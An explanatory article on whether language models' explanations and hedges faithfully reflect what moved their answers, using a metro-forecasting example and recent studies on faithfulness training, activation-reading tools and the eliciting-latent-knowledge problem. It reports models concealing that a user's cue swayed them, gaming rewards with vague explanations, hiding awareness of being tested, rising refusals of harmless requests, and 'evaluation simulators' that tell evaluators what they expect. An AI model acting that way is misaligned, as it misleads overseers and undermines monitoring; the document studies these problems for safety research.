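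The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between how certain a step sounds and the model's internal confidence. A step that sounds 70% certain when the internal confidence is 90% scores 0.8. The two models with the most complete results averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 across five sets of questions, depending on the estimate.

Those scores are less impressive than they look, because they average over only the range of confidence that a model uses. If a model's internal confidence ranges evenly from 60% to 90% and it always sounds 75% certain, its wording is off by 7.5 points on average. It would score 0.925 even though its wording never changes with its confidence.

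Correlations are a better guide. Across individual steps, wording correlated at 0.45 with the estimate from token probabilities, 0.21 with the one from hidden states and 0.16 with the one from repeated steps. So the same reasoning can look moderately faithful or hardly faithful, depending on the estimate used. Prompts that asked for faithful hedging improved accuracy but left faithfulness about the same.

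The mismatch is easier to see in the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which sounded more hesitant without being less confident. On graduate-level questions, this training cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wording score from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence, as estimated from hidden states, went from 0.91 to 0.93.

A model might still use phrases such as "it is likely" in its own consistent way, which a reader could learn. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They averaged each model's internal confidence when it used a phrase, then used that average to predict its confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set.

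Different phrases also had similar averages, so they conveyed little. Their order seemed stable from one set to another largely because sentences without any hedge kept their place. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An aggregator would do better to ask for a number, which developers can train models to calibrate.

### Tests that disagree

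The tests don't all measure the same property. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), researchers trained three models to score well on one measure of faithfulness, then checked their scores on the others. One measure adds a mistake to the model's reasoning, which should change the answer if the answer depends on the reasoning. Another paraphrases the reasoning, which shouldn't change the answer. Improvement on one of these two measures did not consistently carry over to the other.

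An explanation can likewise pass a simulatability test and fail a removal test. An observer may predict the metro model's forecasts well from a general statement such as "I rely on official announcements", even though this announcement had no effect on the model's forecast. Removal tests are the most relevant for an aggregator who wants to subtract shared evidence, because they measure how far each document moved the number. However, they can give very misleading results when documents overlap.

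### Two sources with the same news

Suppose a model starts at 20% and reads three documents. In the first, the operator announces that test trains are running, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. The second is a local news item that only repeats the announcement. The third is a statement from the supplier, which has a ratio of 1.5. The model correctly counts the test trains once.

| Documents in the prompt | Odds | Forecast |
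|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60% |
| All except the announcement | 1.5 | 60% |
| All except the news item | 1.5 | 60% |
| All except the supplier's statement | 1 | 50% |
| Only the supplier's statement | 0.375 | 27% |
| None | 0.25 | 20% |

When the researcher removes one document at a time, the model's probability changes only when she removes the supplier's statement. She would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the news about test trains, which was its strongest evidence. An explanation that truthfully named that news as the main reason would fail the test, while one that named only the supplier's statement would pass.

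She can avoid this mistake by removing documents in groups. Sun describes *Shapley* methods, which average each item's contribution over different combinations of the others. If she added the documents in every possible order, the announcement would multiply the odds by 4 in the half of the orders where it comes before the news item, and by 1 in the other half. Averaging these factors on the log odds scale gives the announcement a ratio of 2. The news item also gets 2 and the supplier's statement gets 1.5, and the three multiply to the correct total of 6.

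The number of runs grows quickly, since five articles have 32 possible combinations. In their analysis of the reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues removed only one article at a time. In 843 of their 1,303 comparisons, the probability moved by five points or less, and some of those articles may have mattered but had a duplicate in the prompt. The researchers also ran each question with no articles, a check that takes little compute. If removing all the articles moves the forecast much further than the single removals would suggest, the articles probably overlap.

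Documents that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose the inspector's report gives only a fault code, and a manual explains that this code means a year's delay. Removing either document would undo the whole effect, so each would appear responsible for all of it. An aggregator who added the two effects would count the delay twice.

Removing groups of documents doesn't help when the model has already learned the same information in training. If it had learned there that test trains were running, its forecast would stay at 60% even after the researcher removed both the announcement and the news item. The researcher could not tell whether the forecast made no use of that information or drew on it from training.

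## Training models to report what moved them

A test that scores explanations can also serve as a reward for training. In the metro example, a developer could delete the operator's announcement from the prompt and see the forecast fall from 60% to 27%. She could then ask another model to predict the new forecast from the original explanation. If she rewards explanations that lead to accurate predictions, the forecasting model gets a higher reward for naming the announcement than for leaving it out. She can do this before the line opens, because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome.

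### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models this way on questions with two possible answers. They paired each question with an altered version, which they made by one of two methods:

- **Cues.** They added a hint to the question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The altered version is the same question without the hint.
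- **Related questions.** A language model wrote a variation, for instance by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts kept only the variations on which the model in training and the model that would predict its answers disagreed.

Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
2. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the altered version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
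3. If the prediction is wrong, the model in training rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The reward discourages a model from hiding that it followed a cue, but not from following it. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b still agreed with her, but it wrote that it would normally have called her action unacceptable and was adjusting its answer to match her view.

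On a set of logic questions, the simulator initially recognised only 12% of the cases where a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it recognised 87%, and it wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The gains extended to cues that were not in the training data. Describing the test in the prompt helped a Qwen model, but training scored 25 points higher on a measure that combines both kinds of error.

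With related questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. On two of the four question sets, this gain came from answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. Neither training on cues nor training on related questions helped with the other.

Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. The combined measure rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts note that language models have long had trouble with negation. If forecasters have the same weakness, a trained model might report the operator's announcement, which raised its forecast, and omit the inspector's report, which lowered it.

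### Asking the model to predict a removal

A developer can also train the model to predict the result of a removal test directly, without a simulator. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what.

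In another experiment, they changed the model's internal activations. While the model completed "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The trained model had to predict whether its answer would change, for example from France to Italy. The table shows how often each model's whole prediction was right:

| Model that predicted Qwen3-8B's answers | Hint removed | Activations replaced |
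|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen almost always predicted that the hint made no difference. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to *privileged access*, meaning a model can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. If they are right, an aggregator would benefit, because nobody outside a model can list what it learned in training.

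### Matching a general description to behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their general behaviour instead of explaining individual answers. A model writes its description without seeing how it behaves on particular prompts, and earns a reward when the description and the behaviour agree.

Their simplest test used 100 named coins with different biases. They first trained a model to produce realistic flips for every coin, but told it the actual bias of only 50. They then asked it to state the bias of 40 others, and scored each answer with the logarithmic scoring rule, using the log probability that a coin with the stated bias would produce the model's own flips.

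They left the last ten coins out of this second stage, and for those coins the R² between the stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every coin the average bias. A model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. So a model can learn to state something it had absorbed only from examples. But it reports only a probability, and can't identify which flips it learned that probability from.

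In a second test, the model had to state rules for which requests it refuses, such as those that involve discrimination. A jury of language models with different ethical outlooks judged whether its responses followed the rules. Pres and colleagues could train either the rules or the responses:

- **Training the rules** made them much more informative. A Gemini model read the rules and wrote requests that it expected the model to refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.
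- **Training the responses** made the model safer but didn't improve its rules. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

The same choice would arise with forecasts. Suppose a model gives the operator's announcement a likelihood ratio of 4, but its forecast moves as if the ratio were 1.5. A developer could train the model to correct the list or to change the forecast. Either would make the two match, but changing the forecast could make it less accurate.

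A model can easily earn this kind of reward by giving vague explanations. Without safeguards, the models tended to give the principle "be safe" for every situation, which no response clearly contradicts. A forecaster could similarly cite "credible sources" for every forecast. Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for specific conditions and by using jurors who would interpret a vague rule differently. The training also needs examples on both sides of a rule. When Pres and colleagues repeated the training with a Qwen model that rarely refuses anything, there were too few refusals to test whether its rules were right.

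### Explanations that mislead strong readers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that such training will work on ordinary explanations. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, where nobody had planted a cause. An investigating model then edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

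In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` 30 times and gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns in 26 of them. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the inputs as a maximum and a minimum, although the code used them differently.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these investigations to train two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and the other to write the investigator's full explanation, including the experiments that supported it.

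The yes-or-no training worked well. On new investigations, including some whose prompts came from a different source, both models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts.

Training models to explain what moved them had mixed results. Five models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the trained models' explanations. The explanations made the weakest models more accurate and the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models described specific edits and their effects with confidence but were often wrong. The strongest models could already predict well from the transcript, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

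Tests with planted cues show the difference between the two kinds of training more clearly. In one test, users gave their own opinion about a personal dispute. In the other, a cue pointed to one answer to an exam question. The table shows how often each trained model said that the cue had affected its answer:

| Model and training | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
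|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, yes-or-no | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| 8B, explanations | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| 397B, yes-or-no | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| 397B, explanations | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

When asked to explain its answer, the 8-billion-parameter model named the cue as the reason almost as often when the cue had no effect as when it did. It had learned to write explanations that mention causes, but not to pick the right cause. The larger model did better, but it still named the cue in about 30% of the cases where the cue made no difference.

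### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how the models learned to explain. Hase and Potts, and Pres and colleagues, rewarded explanations that agreed with the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to imitate an investigator's report, including findings such as "about 93% of the time" from experiments the model had never run. This could teach a model to invent similar findings. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of the investigators' explanations were probably partly wrong. Training on the same investigations with a reward for accurate predictions would test whether imitation was the problem.

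The tasks also differed in how many causes were possible. A planted cue is a single, obvious candidate, and a yes-or-no question names it. To give an open explanation, the model must find the cause among everything in a long prompt. Hase and Potts's own results follow this pattern, with large gains from cues and small gains from related questions.

Forecasting from documents falls between these cases. The aggregator usually has a list of what the model read, so she can ask about each item: "Would your forecast have been at least ten points lower without the operator's announcement?" On this evidence, a trained model would answer this question more reliably than "Why did you say 60%?" Deleting the announcement and running the model again would give a more trustworthy answer, but asking is most useful when there are too many combinations of documents to test them all.

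Karvonen and colleagues' results also count against privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two models, then repeated this with data about the other. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model the data described. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it would take more training data to appear on their more varied questions. If there is no such advantage, a trained model's self-report is a good guess based on its past behaviour, and another model could make the same guess.

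None of these experiments trained a model to explain its forecasts of real events. A developer could do this now for documents in a prompt, because removing a document and rerunning the forecast shows how much that document affected it. Running the same test on something the model learned in training would require retraining the model. The developer would therefore have to hope that a model trained to report honestly on documents would also report honestly on what it learned in training. There is reason for caution, because training on cues failed to carry over to related questions.

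### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to look for the evidence in the model's activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes that reduce a forecaster's activations to one estimate of confidence, while newer tools turn activations into words.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations at some point in the text and writes a description of them. The other produces an attempted reconstruction of the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

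The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods.

An aggregator would like to use such a tool to find evidence that a forecaster draws from memory. If the forecaster's activations represented a second tunnel while it considered the metro line, she would learn that it was relying on the outdated claim, even if no document in the prompt contained it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a related tool, the J++ lens, which identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests,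 it found the intermediate facts behind a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

But a fact can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read activations, including the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and asked it to predict the effects of edits to prompts. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

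The descriptions could also mislead Opus. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name, and lowered its probability that the default setting mattered from 56% to 32%.

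These tests don't rule out other uses for the tools. The tools did better in earlier studies where researchers had trained a model to hide something, perhaps because the hidden subject stood out from the rest of the text. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let Opus alter the activations to see what happened, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Developers may depend more on such tools as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey writes that these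 developments make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a limit on what training can achieve on this problem.

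Their main example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements, so they can check its answers about temperature. But nobody measured the sunshine, so they can only grade answers about the sun against their own best guess.

Suppose the developers' guesses are always right during training. An honest reporter, which says what it believes about the sun, gets full marks. So does an *evaluation simulator*, which says whatever the developers would conclude. Later, the thermometer sticks at a low reading. The AI can tell from the other measurements that something is wrong, but the developers can't, so they conclude that the day was cloudy. The honest reporter still says it was sunny, while the simulator says it was cloudy.

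Friedl and colleagues proved that training may produce the simulator even if the feedback during training is perfect. Their proof treats telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator as separate goals, but the same answers are best for both in every training situation. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and a method that judges agents only by their performance provides no grounds for rejecting it.

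The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The training depends only on what the agent does, and could produce any agent that performs perfectly in the training situations.
- The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and the agent is right about what it observes.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the honest answer is the value that the agent considers most likely.

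The theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, that training could produce any perfect performer. If that holds and a dishonest perfect performer exists, training could produce it. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this, which could be high or very low. A training method might favour honest agents for some other reason, such as honesty being simpler to learn, and then the theorem wouldn't apply.

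Friedl and colleagues also proved a stronger result for cases where evaluators make predictable mistakes during training. Under some further conditions, including that the agent's answers affect only its score, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Such an agent gets more reward by repeating the evaluators' mistakes than by correcting them.

Removal tests can make predictable mistakes of this kind. When both the operator's announcement and a news item reported the test trains, deleting either one left the forecast at 60%. A developer who removes one document at a time would therefore mark "the test trains moved my forecast" as false. A capable model trained on enough such examples would probably learn to leave out its strongest evidence whenever two documents report it. Removing documents in groups would correct this mistake, unless the model also knew about the test trains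 from memory.

The probability itself is easier to protect. Once it is known whether the metro line opened, the developer can score the forecast against the outcome instead of anybody's opinion, so the model can't raise its score by fooling a judge. Friedl and colleagues point out that scoring rules give an agent a reason to be honest when it expects a score, but developers also want honest answers when no score will follow.

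The theorem leaves developers several options. They can add training situations in which they would previously have been wrong, for instance by installing a sunshine recorder at some weather stations. This rules out simulators that would repeat those mistakes. They can also base feedback on both the model's answers and its activations, in which case the theorem no longer applies. To do that for evidence, they would need a tool that can distinguish the facts that moved a forecast from those that were merely present, and the available tools couldn't do this in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.
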